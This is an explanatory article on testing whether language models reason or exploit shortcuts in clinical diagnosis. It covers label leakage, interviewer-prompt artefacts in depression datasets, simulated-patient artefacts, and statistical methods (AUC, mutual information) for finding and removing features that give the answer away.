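# Do language models reason or pattern-match on clinical tasks? Testing by removing features that give the answer away

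## Reasoning, pattern-matching and shortcuts in clinical classification

Clinical classification means assigning a patient's case to one of a fixed set of categories, most often diagnoses, using the information in the record. Large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word) do this well on many tests. However, a model that gives the correct diagnosis may have combined the findings or relied on a single item in the record. Researchers try to tell which it did mainly by removing such items and measuring how well the model still performs.

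In an invented case, a 58-year-old man has had a weak right hand for eight months and has begun to trip over his left foot. The muscles of the hand and forearm have wasted, the tongue is thin and twitches, the left leg is stiff with brisk reflexes, and sensation is normal. His medication list includes a blood pressure tablet and riluzole. The correct diagnosis is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

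A model could diagnose ALS from the findings. Wasting and twitching suggest damage to the nerve cells that run out to the muscles, while stiffness and brisk reflexes suggest damage higher up, in the cells that run down from the brain. A compressed spinal cord in the neck can cause wasted arms and stiff legs together, but it usually causes numbness too, and it cannot waste the tongue, whose nerve comes from the brainstem. No single finding establishes the diagnosis. A model could also infer ALS from the mention of riluzole, which doctors prescribe almost only for that disease. In that case, the findings in the tongue, leg and hand would not affect its answer.

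### What accuracy measures

In the usual set-up each case has an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$. The input consists of features, which may be symptoms, test results and drugs in a table or simply the words of a note. The label is the diagnosis that counts as correct. A classifier is a function $f$ from inputs to labels, and its accuracy on $N$ test cases is the share it gets right:

$$\text{accuracy}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

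The bracketed term equals 1 when the answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The score depends only on the answers, so two quite different rules can get the same score. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 neurology records, 100 of them from patients with ALS, and all 100 of those patients take riluzole while none of the other 900 do. A rule that combines the findings perfectly scores 100%, and so does a rule that searches for the word "riluzole". If the test set instead holds records from 1,000 patients with the same mix of diseases at their first visit, before anyone has prescribed anything, the riluzole rule labels them all "not ALS". It misses all 100 patients with the disease but still scores 90%, because the other 900 answers are right.

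### Reasoning and pattern-matching as claims about behaviour

Testing for reasoning requires a narrow definition of the word. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, borrows a general one, "the process of drawing conclusions based on available information". The riluzole rule satisfies that definition, since the medication list is available information. Medical education has no agreed alternative. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) treat the lack of a common definition as a settled finding. They adopt a working definition in which a reasoner integrates and updates information across time and sources to form, revise and justify a view of the patient's problem.

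If a model "integrates" the findings and can "revise" its answer, the answer should depend on the findings in the right way, which an experimenter can test by editing the case. In this behavioural sense, a model reasons on a clinical task to the extent that its answer changes when an edit changes the correct diagnosis and stays the same when an edit does not. It pattern-matches to the extent that its answer follows a feature or a familiar cluster of features, whether or not the rest of the case still supports that answer. Both are matters of degree, and a model may reason on some cases and pattern-match on others.

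Applied to the man with the weak hand, the test looks like this:

| Edit to the case | Correct response | Rule that combines findings | Rule that looks for riluzole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete riluzole | Still ALS | Still ALS | Switches to "not ALS" |
| With riluzole already deleted, make the tongue normal and add numb hands and a scan showing a compressed cord in the neck | Switches to cord compression | Switches to cord compression | "Not ALS" before and after |
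| Change the brand of blood pressure tablet | Still ALS | Still ALS | Still ALS |

The last row does not distinguish between the rules. A model can ignore every irrelevant detail and still depend on one word, so giving the same answer after irrelevant edits is weak evidence of reasoning unless the model also changes its answer after decisive ones.

Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which edits should matter, and the answer is not always clear. Changing the patient's age from 58 to 18 makes ALS much less likely but still possible, so a model should become less confident in ALS and perhaps rank the candidate diagnoses differently. The decision is harder if riluzole stays on the medication list while the findings are changed to those of cord compression. A careful doctor would want to know who prescribed the drug and why, and no single label is obviously correct.

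These claims are about inputs and outputs, not about the internal process, meaning the computation that turns the words of the case into an answer. The term "reasoning behaviour" can confuse the two, since *Critique of impure reason* uses it for the flow of logic inside the system that leads to a conclusion, which is part of the process. Editing tests give only indirect evidence about that process. If the model gives the same answer after riluzole is deleted, it did not need the drug name to produce that answer, but many different computations could have produced it from the remaining text.

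Jiang and colleagues use "expressed" clinical reasoning to mean the reasoning shown in a model's response, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) had a medical expert annotate 50 chains of thought (the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer) that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022, had produced for US licensing exam questions. Sixteen of the 50 ended in the correct answer. Of those, 15 contained at least one correct reasoning step, but 2 also contained an incorrect one and 4 showed wrong or insufficient knowledge. Among the 34 that ended in a wrong answer, 20 contained a correct reasoning step. The model is long obsolete, and 50 texts with one annotator is a small sample, but some correct answers clearly came with flawed reasoning, and some wrong answers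 came with correct steps. A model could also write a faultless paragraph about the tongue and the stiff leg after it had chosen its answer based on the word "riluzole", so whether explanations reflect the process needs separate tests.

### Shortcuts

Machine learning researchers have studied rules like the riluzole rule for years, mostly in image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. The paper distinguishes shortcuts from rules that fit the training examples but fail on new examples from the same distribution, meaning the same source sampled in the same way. Shortcuts work on those new examples but fail when the data differ systematically from the training set, while the intended solution still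 works.

In their toy example of this nesting, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network scores well on new pictures with this arrangement but does no better than chance when the experimenters move the shapes. It had learned to use location instead of shape, and nothing in the training data indicated which of the two was intended.

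The same paper describes a medical case with this structure, in which a classifier detected pneumonia well on chest X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scans, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital's pneumonia rate, with little information about the lungs. Geirhos and colleagues attribute such failures to training, which favours any feature that separates the classes in the available data, regardless of how that feature relates to the rest of the object. Larger datasets do not solve this by themselves, since systematic biases persist even in very large and varied collections.

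A network trained on stars and moons learns its shortcut from the same dataset that researchers use to test it. A general-purpose language model is often tested on a clinical benchmark without having been trained on it, so it cannot have learned that benchmark's quirks from the training split. It can still take a shortcut, because the association between riluzole and ALS appears throughout the medical text used to train such models. The association is true, and a rule that relies on it fails only when the drug is absent or was prescribed for another reason.

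The intended rule depends on the purpose, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that it is "in the eye of the beholder". Riluzole is a good clue for software that assigns billing codes to finished hospital records, but it is useless for software meant to help a doctor who does not yet have a diagnosis. In that second setting, a high score that relies on riluzole is misleading.

The paper also proposes a rule, adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice on animal behaviour, that results should never be attributed to high-level abilities if shortcut learning can adequately explain them. This is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that a model which used a shortcut has no other way of solving the task. Geirhos and colleagues say explicitly that networks may well acquire high-level abilities. A model may answer from riluzole when the record mentions the drug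 and from the tongue and reflex findings when it does not. Accuracy on the intact records cannot distinguish that model from one that can use only the drug.

### Memorised test items

Memorisation is a separate problem that inflates scores in much the same way. A model has memorised a test item when it reproduces the answer because that item, or a close copy, was in its training data. The paper on shortcuts gives the example of Bob, a student who learns a history chapter by rote and does well in a multiple-choice exam, but would fail a more general test. It also notes that a lookup table would do as well as a neural network if the only aim were to reproduce a dataset's labels.

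Memorisation and shortcuts require different tests. New questions from the same source can reveal memorisation, since the model has no stored answer for them, but they don't reveal a shortcut, because they contain the same cue. Deleting the cue reveals the shortcut but may miss memorisation. If the case of the man with the weak hand had appeared in the training data with its answer, the age, the hand and the tripping could be enough for the model to retrieve "ALS" even after the experimenter had removed riluzole. The unchanged answer would then look like reasoning from the findings. A removal experiment on a public benchmark therefore needs a separate check for memorised items.

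### Physicians recognise patterns too

Doctors also rely on pattern-matching when they diagnose. *Transforming clinical reasoning*, a 2026 review, reports that pattern recognition is the diagnostic strategy experienced practitioners use most, and describes it as rapid, largely unconscious and triggered by a few salient cues. Psychologists usually describe diagnosis with dual-process theory, which separates fast, automatic, associative thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate, rule-based thinking (System 2). Slow thinking is not always better. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a 2023 review, notes that fast thinking sometimes produces highly accurate decisions from little information.

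According to one influential account, doctors recognise illness scripts. Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1996), in *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component*, describe these as packages of knowledge about how a disease typically runs. Each script has three components: the enabling conditions, which are background facts that make the disease more or less likely; the fault, which is the underlying malfunction; and the consequences, which are the complaints, signs and symptoms. A few early facts activate a whole script, and the doctor then fills it in with the patient's details.

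Experienced doctors seem to stand out mainly in how they use a patient's background. In an earlier study that Custers and colleagues summarise, adding this background (the "enabling conditions") to a bare complaint raised diagnostic accuracy by about 37% among recently graduated doctors and by about 75% among experienced family physicians. They also cite research from the 1970s on problem-solving, which found no difference between excellent and average physicians in the number of hypotheses they considered or the share of critical findings they uncovered. The experts differed mainly in the quality of their first hypotheses. A test that counted only slow, explicit deliberation as reasoning would therefore undervalue much of what experts do.

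Custers and colleagues list current medication among the enabling conditions, so a doctor who notices riluzole and thinks of ALS is practising ordinary, competent medicine. They also describe the link between enabling conditions and disease as probabilistic, not causal. Heavy drinking, for example, makes pancreatitis more likely in general, even if the two are unrelated in a given patient. Reliance on correlations therefore cannot distinguish a model's shortcut from medical judgement. Nor can reliance on a single cue, because some findings, called pathognomonic, are so specific to one disease that they establish it.

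It is useful to distinguish patterns that carry medical evidence from patterns specific to a dataset. A wasted tongue points towards ALS in any hospital, even before diagnosis, whereas a metal token on an X-ray points towards pneumonia only among the hospitals that supplied the scans. Riluzole doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its link to ALS holds everywhere, but doctors usually prescribe it after they have diagnosed the disease. This makes it a case of label leakage, meaning information that is in the record only because somebody already knew the answer. Local disease rates are also hard to categorise. A doctor rightly expects more pneumonia in a hospital that sees a lot of it, but the X-ray classifier went wrong by relying mostly on those rates.

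### Three datasets that recur

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from three collections of cases, which differ in the sources of their cases and labels.

MedQA consists of questions from medical board exams. In *What Disease Does This Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2021) collected 12,723 of them in English, each with four answer options, in the style of the US licensing exam. In a sample of 100, they found that 98 described a patient before asking for something such as a diagnosis or treatment. Their best method answered 36.7% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.1%, according to figures compiled by Liévin and colleagues, against a passing score of 60% and an expert score of 87%. Because of the exam format, these scores are limited evidence of how well a model would perform in practice. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which a leading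 model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real clinical cases.

MIMIC-IV contains real hospital records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The current version covers 364,627 people and 546,028 hospital stays between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). It includes laboratory results and prescriptions, and a linked collection adds the free text of radiology reports and discharge summaries. Trained staff assign the diagnosis codes after reading the signed notes (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*), so a model that predicts the codes from those notes is working from the same text as the people who assigned them.

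DDXPlus contains no real patients. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *DDXPlus*, simulated about 1.3 million of them from a medical knowledge base, covering 49 diseases that can bring a patient in with a cough, a sore throat or trouble breathing; *H-DDx* (2025), which uses 730 of the cases to test models, puts the average record at about 10 symptoms and 3 items of medical history. For each patient the simulation draws a disease $d$ and then draws most findings $e$ independently of one another, given the disease, age and sex:

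$$p(E \mid d, \text{age}, \text{sex}) = \prod_{e \in E} p(e \mid d, \text{age}, \text{sex})$$

Once a patient's disease is set, the simulation draws each finding independently of the others, except that findings that depend on another symptom are drawn only when the patient has that symptom. Each finding therefore carries a nearly fixed weight for or against each disease, and a program that adds up the weights comes close to the best possible answer without representing how findings interact. Fansi Tchango and colleagues also discarded every simulated patient whose disease did not appear on the shortlist of an existing rule-based diagnosis program.

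## Why some clinical features give the answer away

Riluzole gives ALS away because a doctor prescribed it after making the diagnosis. Other items in clinical data settle the label for quite different reasons. A trivially discriminative feature is any item of input that almost settles the label by itself, so that a classifier need not use the rest of the case. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how strong such a feature is. For a disease $d$ and a feature $e$:

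$$\frac{P(d \mid e)}{P(\text{not } d \mid e)} = \frac{P(d)}{P(\text{not } d)} \times \frac{P(e \mid d)}{P(e \mid \text{not } d)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the feature occurs in patients with and without the disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 neurology patients have ALS, and the drug riluzole appears in the records of 90 of them and 1 of the other 900. The odds of ALS start at 1 to 9, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 1/900, or 810. Seeing the drug name therefore raises the odds to 90 to 1, and little else in the record could change the answer.

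The formula has no term for why the feature and the disease occur together. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, say that no statistical method can detect leakage, and that researchers need to understand how each predictor relates to the outcome over time. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as introducing information about the target that should not be legitimately available. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, compiled reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. One of their eight types of leakage is the use of illegitimate features. They don't divide this type further because whether a feature is legitimate depends so much on the problem.

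In clinical data, features that give the answer away mostly come from the label, what doctors did once they knew the diagnosis, the habits of whoever collected the data, the program that simulated the patients, or the disease itself.

### The label restated

The simplest giveaway is the name of the disease. For a model that predicts delirium in hospital patients, *A scalable approach for developing clinical risk prediction applications in different hospitals* (2021) removed every extracted medical term containing "DELIR". Searching for exact labels can miss the same answer in other words. *Note2Narr* is a system that expands counsellors' sparse notes on students into longer narratives. Its narratives for 224 students copied no complete labels, but a looser search, for a severity word near the name of the student's actual condition (as in "moderate depression"), found the answer in the narratives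 of 14 students.

A test score can restate the label too. Q-CHAT-10 is a ten-question checklist that parents complete about a toddler, and researchers have trained autism classifiers on a public set of 1,054 completed checklists. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) showed in *Label leakage unmasked* that the label in this dataset is just the checklist score with a cut-off applied, not a clinician's diagnosis. All 728 children who scored above 3 are labelled "yes", and all 326 others are labelled "no".

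Ben Ammar and Karamti then merged these records with 6,075 from a similar questionnaire, mostly for older children and adults, and trained classifiers on progressively fewer features. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With the total score included, the best classifiers reached 1.000. Without the total but with the ten answers, they reached 0.946, because the total is the sum of those answers. With only age, sex, family history of autism and history of jaundice, they reached 0.766. Even this last figure is inflated, because about 69% of the toddlers were positive compared with about 30% of the other group, so a classifier gains a good deal by using age to tell which dataset a record came from.

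### Consequences of the diagnosis

Doctors act on a diagnosis, so the record of what they did can reveal it. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues criticised a model that predicted new cases of hypertension within a year with an AUROC of 0.870. Five of its six most important variables were common blood pressure drugs, such as lisinopril and losartan. The model may therefore have been identifying patients who already had hypertension but whose records did not yet list it. The same letter reports a small experiment on patients with COVID-19, in which removing mechanical ventilation from a model's input lowered its AUROC for predicting admission to intensive care from 0.76 to 0.64. Ventilation usually begins after admission.

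Diagnosis codes cause the same problem on a larger scale. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used only the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital across 422,534 admissions. A simple logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, better than published models that also used much of the rest of the record. Its strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Staff finalise these codes after discharge, so they aren't available when a forecast would be useful. MIMIC's documentation warns against using them this way, but Ramadan and colleagues found 92 studies that predicted outcomes within a hospital stay, and 37 of them used codes from that same stay.

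The usual remedy is to cut the record off at a fixed time. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) treats the first 48 hours as the safe window for predicting death in intensive care, because comfort-care orders and the withdrawal of treatment near the end of a stay can directly reveal the outcome. Researchers who use a cut-off can still include a variable that depends on later events. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its 48-hour model included the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until discharge.

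A cut-off also fails when a note written before it describes what will happen afterwards. In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) and a companion paper, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), Cho, Sutari and colleagues tried to predict which patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery. The companion paper covers 1,956 operations at one hospital, 438 of them followed by next-day discharge. For those 438, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery, but these still contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow" and "likely home POD1" (the first day after the operation).

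The researchers trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model adapted to clinical text, on these notes and found that it relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and "dc". They then masked the most influential discharge words in the training notes and retrained the model. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85, and it caught 57% of next-day discharges, down from 68%.

The small fall in AUROC is hard to interpret. The model may have found real signs of recovery in the notes, or it may have used hints that the masking left behind. In the researchers' example, masking removes "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" but leaves "Likely home". They also didn't compare this with masking random words, so some of the fall may come from losing text of any kind.

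The time filter may also leak the answer. For patients who stayed longer, it excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards, which would allow notes from later days of a long stay. A note from the third day after surgery shows that the patient did not go home on the first. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes this as a common error, in which researchers collect data over different periods for positive and negative cases and the difference reveals the label.

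### The behaviour of whoever collected the data

Some features reflect how people gathered or recorded information. In one of the models Ramadan and colleagues built to predict death, a code for a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in importance. They suggest that clinicians who document such a minor problem are probably looking after a stable patient.

The best-documented case is DAIC-WOZ, a collection of English-language interviews that researchers use to train depression classifiers. In the interviews, 189 participants spoke to Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room. Each participant has a depression rating from a questionnaire. Ellie had a fixed stock of 191 prompts, including neutral sounds ("uh huh"), expressions of sympathy or surprise, requests to say more, and questions on subjects such as sleep. The choice of prompt could depend on what the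 participant had just said.

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained two kinds of classifier, each once on the participants' answers alone and once on Ellie's prompts alone. One was Longformer, a language model for long documents, and the other was a graph network, which links words to interviews and so shows which words it associates with depression. The researchers scored both by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, averaged over the depressed and control groups. Both classifiers did better with the prompts, which contain nothing the participants said. Longformer scored 0.84 from the prompts and 0.72 from the answers, and the graph network scored 0.88 from the prompts and 0.85 from the answers.

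The evaluation covered just 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. Judging by the scores for the two groups, Longformer made nine errors using the answers and five using the prompts, while the graph network made five and four. The graph network therefore got only one fewer interview wrong with the prompts than with the answers.

The words that the graph network associated with depression were spread throughout the participants' answers, but in Ellie's prompts they clustered in a short stretch after the midpoint, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. Longformer showed the same pattern when the researchers trained it on half-interviews. It scored 0.60 on the first half of the prompts and 0.84 on the second half, which matched its score on all the prompts. On the first and second halves of the answers, it scored 0.67 and 0.73.

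In one interview, Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression, then how long ago, whether they still go to therapy, and why they stopped. The graph network classified the interview from four other questions in that passage and gave no weight to the diagnosis question. Ellie may ask anyone that question, but she asks the follow-ups after a "yes", so they reveal the participant's answer.

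Burdisso and colleagues call this a shortcut, and they deliberately exploited it. By labelling a participant depressed only when the prompt-based and answer-based graph networks agreed, they reached 0.90, then the highest score from text alone. A past diagnosis is relevant to whether someone is depressed now, and participants also disclose it in their own answers. But the follow-up questions reveal it only if the interviewer reacts to a "yes" in the same way, so a classifier that depends on them may fail with a different interviewer.

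Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison and extended it to two more collections. E-DAIC uses the same interview format, but with a fully automatic Ellie. ANDROIDS contains Italian interviews with 64 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression and 52 controls. These are the F1 scores from development data:

| Dataset | Classifier | Answers only | Prompts only |
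|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC | Graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The ANDROIDS result is striking because the interviewers were told to say very little. The graph network concentrated on questions about family, work and the past week in ANDROIDS, and on questions about coping and therapy in the two Ellie collections. The evidence in the participants' answers was spread much more widely, as in the 2024 study.

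Results on separate test interviews are more mixed. On DAIC-WOZ, Longformer scored clearly higher from the participants' answers (0.68) than from the interviewer's prompts (0.53), while the graph network scored slightly higher from the prompts (0.62 against 0.59). On E-DAIC, Longformer scored 0.40 from the answers and 0.56 from the prompts. ANDROIDS has no separate test set. The E-DAIC and ANDROIDS transcripts were produced by speech-recognition software, and in one excerpt the interviewer says "Thanks for watching!", so some of the interviewer text is probably noise. The evidence is good that the interviewer's side of a conversation can reveal the label, but much weaker that it generally reveals more than the participant's side.

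### Artefacts of simulation

Simulated patients can be easy to classify because they follow rules more consistently than real patients do. *NLICE* (2024) describes early disease modules in Synthea, a generator of artificial patient records, in which every patient with a disease has all of its symptoms. A single missing symptom therefore rules the disease out, which it seldom does in real patients. *Extracting Diagnosis Pathways from Electronic Health Records Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses synthetic anaemia cases that the researchers labelled with a decision tree, a fixed sequence of checks on the patient's values. They expected a decision-tree classifier to do very well on these cases because it only has to recover the rule that produced the labels. The rule-based filter in DDXPlus also makes that dataset easier because, as Fansi Tchango and colleagues note, it can remove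 patients who have too few findings to suggest their disease.

Interactive tests can also give the answer away. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which a doctor or a model must ask for each finding. A second language model, the gatekeeper, answers from the case file. In pilot studies it replied "Not Available" whenever the published case lacked the requested result. This revealed which requests did not lead towards the diagnosis, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Because the case file includes the diagnosis, the invented results could leak it, although Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, found no such leakage into simulated laboratory results.

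### Pathognomonic findings

Some findings settle the diagnosis because the disease itself produces them. Koplik's spots, for example, are small white spots inside the cheeks that textbooks treat as pathognomonic of measles. They usually appear before the rash, so a doctor can see them before anyone has diagnosed measles. Very few patients without measles have them, so the likelihood ratio is very high, as it is for riluzole and ALS. Their absence is much weaker evidence against measles, because many patients with measles have no visible spots when the doctor looks.

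A model that answers "measles" when a case mentions "Koplik's spots" has good medical grounds for its answer, but it has done no more inference than one that answers "ALS" when a case mentions "riluzole".

### When a strong feature is legitimate

A strong feature is legitimate if it was available when the decision had to be made and if it is medically related to the disease, as a cause or an effect, rather than linked to it only through someone's response to the patient or the way the dataset was made.

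| Feature and task | Available in time? | Bears medically on the disease or outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Code for brain death, when predicting death on the first day | No | Yes |
| Riluzole, when diagnosing ALS at a first visit | No | Only through a doctor's earlier diagnosis |
| Ellie's follow-up questions, when detecting depression | Yes, after the interview | Only through the interviewer's response |
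| A complete set of symptoms in every simulated patient | Yes | No, the completeness comes from the program |
| Koplik's spots, when diagnosing measles | Yes | Yes |

It can be hard to tell whether a feature was available at the time of prediction, because some dates in hospital records show when an event happened, not when someone entered it. The "present on admission" flag is also unreliable for this purpose, because coders add it after assigning the diagnosis codes. Ramadan and colleagues advise researchers to fix the time of prediction in advance and use only data that the record system had stored by then. Chronic conditions recorded at earlier visits can meet this standard, so a model may properly use a known history of diabetes.

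As with riluzole and billing codes, whether a model should use a feature also depends on whose decision the model is meant to support. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that some label leakage is appropriate, and that the common "no time machine" rule is too simple. That rule allows only information available when the prediction is made. A manager who needs to know how many beds will be free tomorrow should use a surgeon's note that says "likely home tomorrow", and Cho and colleagues concede that some of the discharge language they masked may be legitimate planning. But the same note is useless to software that advises the surgeon on whether the patient is ready to leave, because the software would be repeating the surgeon's own opinion.

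A feature can therefore be available and still make the task pointless. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that predicting hypertension is trivial if the doctor already knows that the patient takes blood pressure drugs. Similarly, an order for antibiotics shows that a doctor already suspected sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, whereas fever comes from the illness itself.

Koplik's spots meet both criteria, and software that helps doctors diagnose measles should use them. A researcher who wants to test inference may still remove them, because a model can solve any case that mentions the spots by looking up one association. A correct answer then doesn't show whether the model could have combined the fever, cough, red eyes and rash. Without the spots, however, even an ideal diagnostician would make some mistakes, because the remaining findings also fit other infections.

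Nori and colleagues avoid the choice by using a gatekeeper that discloses a pathognomonic result only when the player requests the exact confirmatory test. The player therefore normally has to suspect the disease on weaker evidence first. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies for faults, including pathognomonic results disclosed too early. They flagged eight and, after discussing them, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

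## How trivially discriminative features are found and removed

Deciding whether a feature is legitimate takes medical judgement, but a set of clinical notes can contain thousands of distinct words, and nobody can check them all by hand. Researchers therefore use simple statistics to find the features that deserve a closer look. A full procedure has seven steps, though most of the studies described here carry out only some of them:

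1. Fix the moment at which the model has to make its prediction, and discard everything that entered the record later.
2. Score each remaining feature alone, to see how well it separates the diagnoses.
3. Train shallow baselines, which are simple classifiers such as logistic regression on word counts, and partial-input baselines, which see only a part of the input that should not suffice.
4. Have clinicians review the strongest features.
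5. Delete the features that the clinicians reject, along with their proxies (features that stand in for a deleted one because the two are correlated).
6. Rerun the baselines on what is left, and return to the review if they still do suspiciously well.
7. Report the model's scores before and after the deletion, on the same cases.

### Fixing the decision time

Whether a feature comes too late depends on the moment it is compared with. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a review, counts a feature as temporal leakage if its timestamp is later than the outcome's, as with a dialysis code. This rule misses a drug that a doctor prescribed on suspicion a week before anyone entered the diagnosis. A cut-off at the start of the first consultation would exclude both the drug and the dialysis code.

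The review also looks for features that are part of the disease's definition, regardless of when they were recorded. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from creatinine in the blood and albumin in the urine. A model that receives those values is applying the definition, much like the classifiers that received the autism checklist score.

### Scoring each feature alone

Suppose a dataset contains 100 patients with a disease and 100 controls without it, and a drug appears in the records of 90 patients and 2 controls. A rule that diagnoses the disease whenever the record lists the drug is right about 90 patients and 98 controls, or 188 out of 200 people (94%).

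Accuracy depends on the mix of patients and controls, so researchers often use the AUC, which is the AUROC of the previous section applied to one feature. If $x^+$ is the feature's value in a randomly chosen patient and $x^-$ its value in a randomly chosen control, then:

$$\text{AUC} = P(x^+ > x^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(x^+ = x^-)$$

For a yes-or-no feature present in a share $a$ of patients and a share $b$ of controls, the AUC simplifies to $(1 + a - b)/2$. The drug's AUC is $(1 + 0.90 - 0.02)/2 = 0.94$. An AUC well below 0.5 is just as informative as one well above it, because the feature is then evidence against the disease.

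Mutual information measures how far a feature reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the feature is known, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With equal numbers of patients and controls, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Only 2 of the 92 people on the drug are controls, which leaves 0.15 bits of uncertainty in that group. Of the 108 people not on the drug, 10 are patients, which leaves 0.45 bits. The average, weighted by group size, is about 0.31 bits, so knowing whether someone takes the drug removes about 0.69 bits of uncertainty.

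The table compares the drug with three other invented features: fatigue, a blood test doctors use to monitor the drug's side effects, and the phrase "known case of" followed by the disease's name.

| Feature | Patients | Controls | Accuracy of the one-feature rule | AUC | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 90 | 2 | 94% | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Monitoring blood test | 80 | 6 | 87% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
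| Fatigue | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| "Known case of" phrase | 10 | 0 | 55% | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The phrase has the lowest AUC of the four, even though it always identifies the label when it occurs, because it is absent from the records of 190 of the 200 people. Mutual information ranks it only slightly above fatigue. In free text, where each giveaway may appear in only a few notes, the share of people with the feature who have the disease is also worth checking. This is 100% for the phrase, 98% for the drug and 60% for fatigue.

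When a dataset has many diagnoses, each feature also needs a separate score for each diagnosis. Suppose there are 24 equally common diseases, and one word appears in every case of one disease and in no other case. Its mutual information with the full set of labels is only about 0.25 bits out of a possible 4.58, because it does not help to tell the other 23 diseases apart. But its AUC for distinguishing that one disease from all the rest is 1.

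Computing these scores on the training cases is also safer. Among thousands of words, some will match the labels of a small test set by chance, and deleting them would make the test needlessly harder.

### Where to set the threshold

No AUC value marks where a feature becomes trivial. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes a software package that flags any feature with an AUC of 0.90 or more. That threshold flags the invented drug but not the blood test, which still gives 87% accuracy by itself. Lowering it to 0.85 would flag the test, but lowering it to 0.60 would also flag fatigue, an ordinary symptom that a model ought to use.

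The score also depends on the control group. If the controls were healthy volunteers and only 5 of them reported fatigue, the AUC for fatigue would rise from 0.60 to about 0.78, although its relation to the disease would be the same. A strict threshold would then remove real signs of illness because healthy people rarely have them.

For these reasons, a threshold is better for choosing which features clinicians review than for deciding which to delete. A generous threshold, such as an AUC of 0.70 or a 90% share with the disease, takes some of the reviewers' time but doesn't remove any features automatically.

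Even a generous threshold can miss features that give the answer away only in combination. Suppose two clinics each supply half of the patients and half of the controls. Clinic A gave its patients a long questionnaire and its controls a short one, while clinic B did the reverse. Clinic and questionnaire length each have an AUC of 0.5 alone, but together they identify every patient. Logistic regression on the two columns would miss this because it only adds the weighted columns together. A decision tree that splits on clinic and then on questionnaire length can separate the two groups.

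Many weak features can also give the answer away when combined. If 59 features were each as weak as fatigue, present in 60% of patients and 40% of controls, and independent of one another within each group, a simple majority vote would be right about 94% of the time, as often as the drug. A program can therefore do the task by counting, which isn't necessarily a flaw, since much of diagnosis involves combining weak evidence. To detect such combinations, Korkmaz's package includes a joint scan of all the features, and shallow baselines serve the same purpose.

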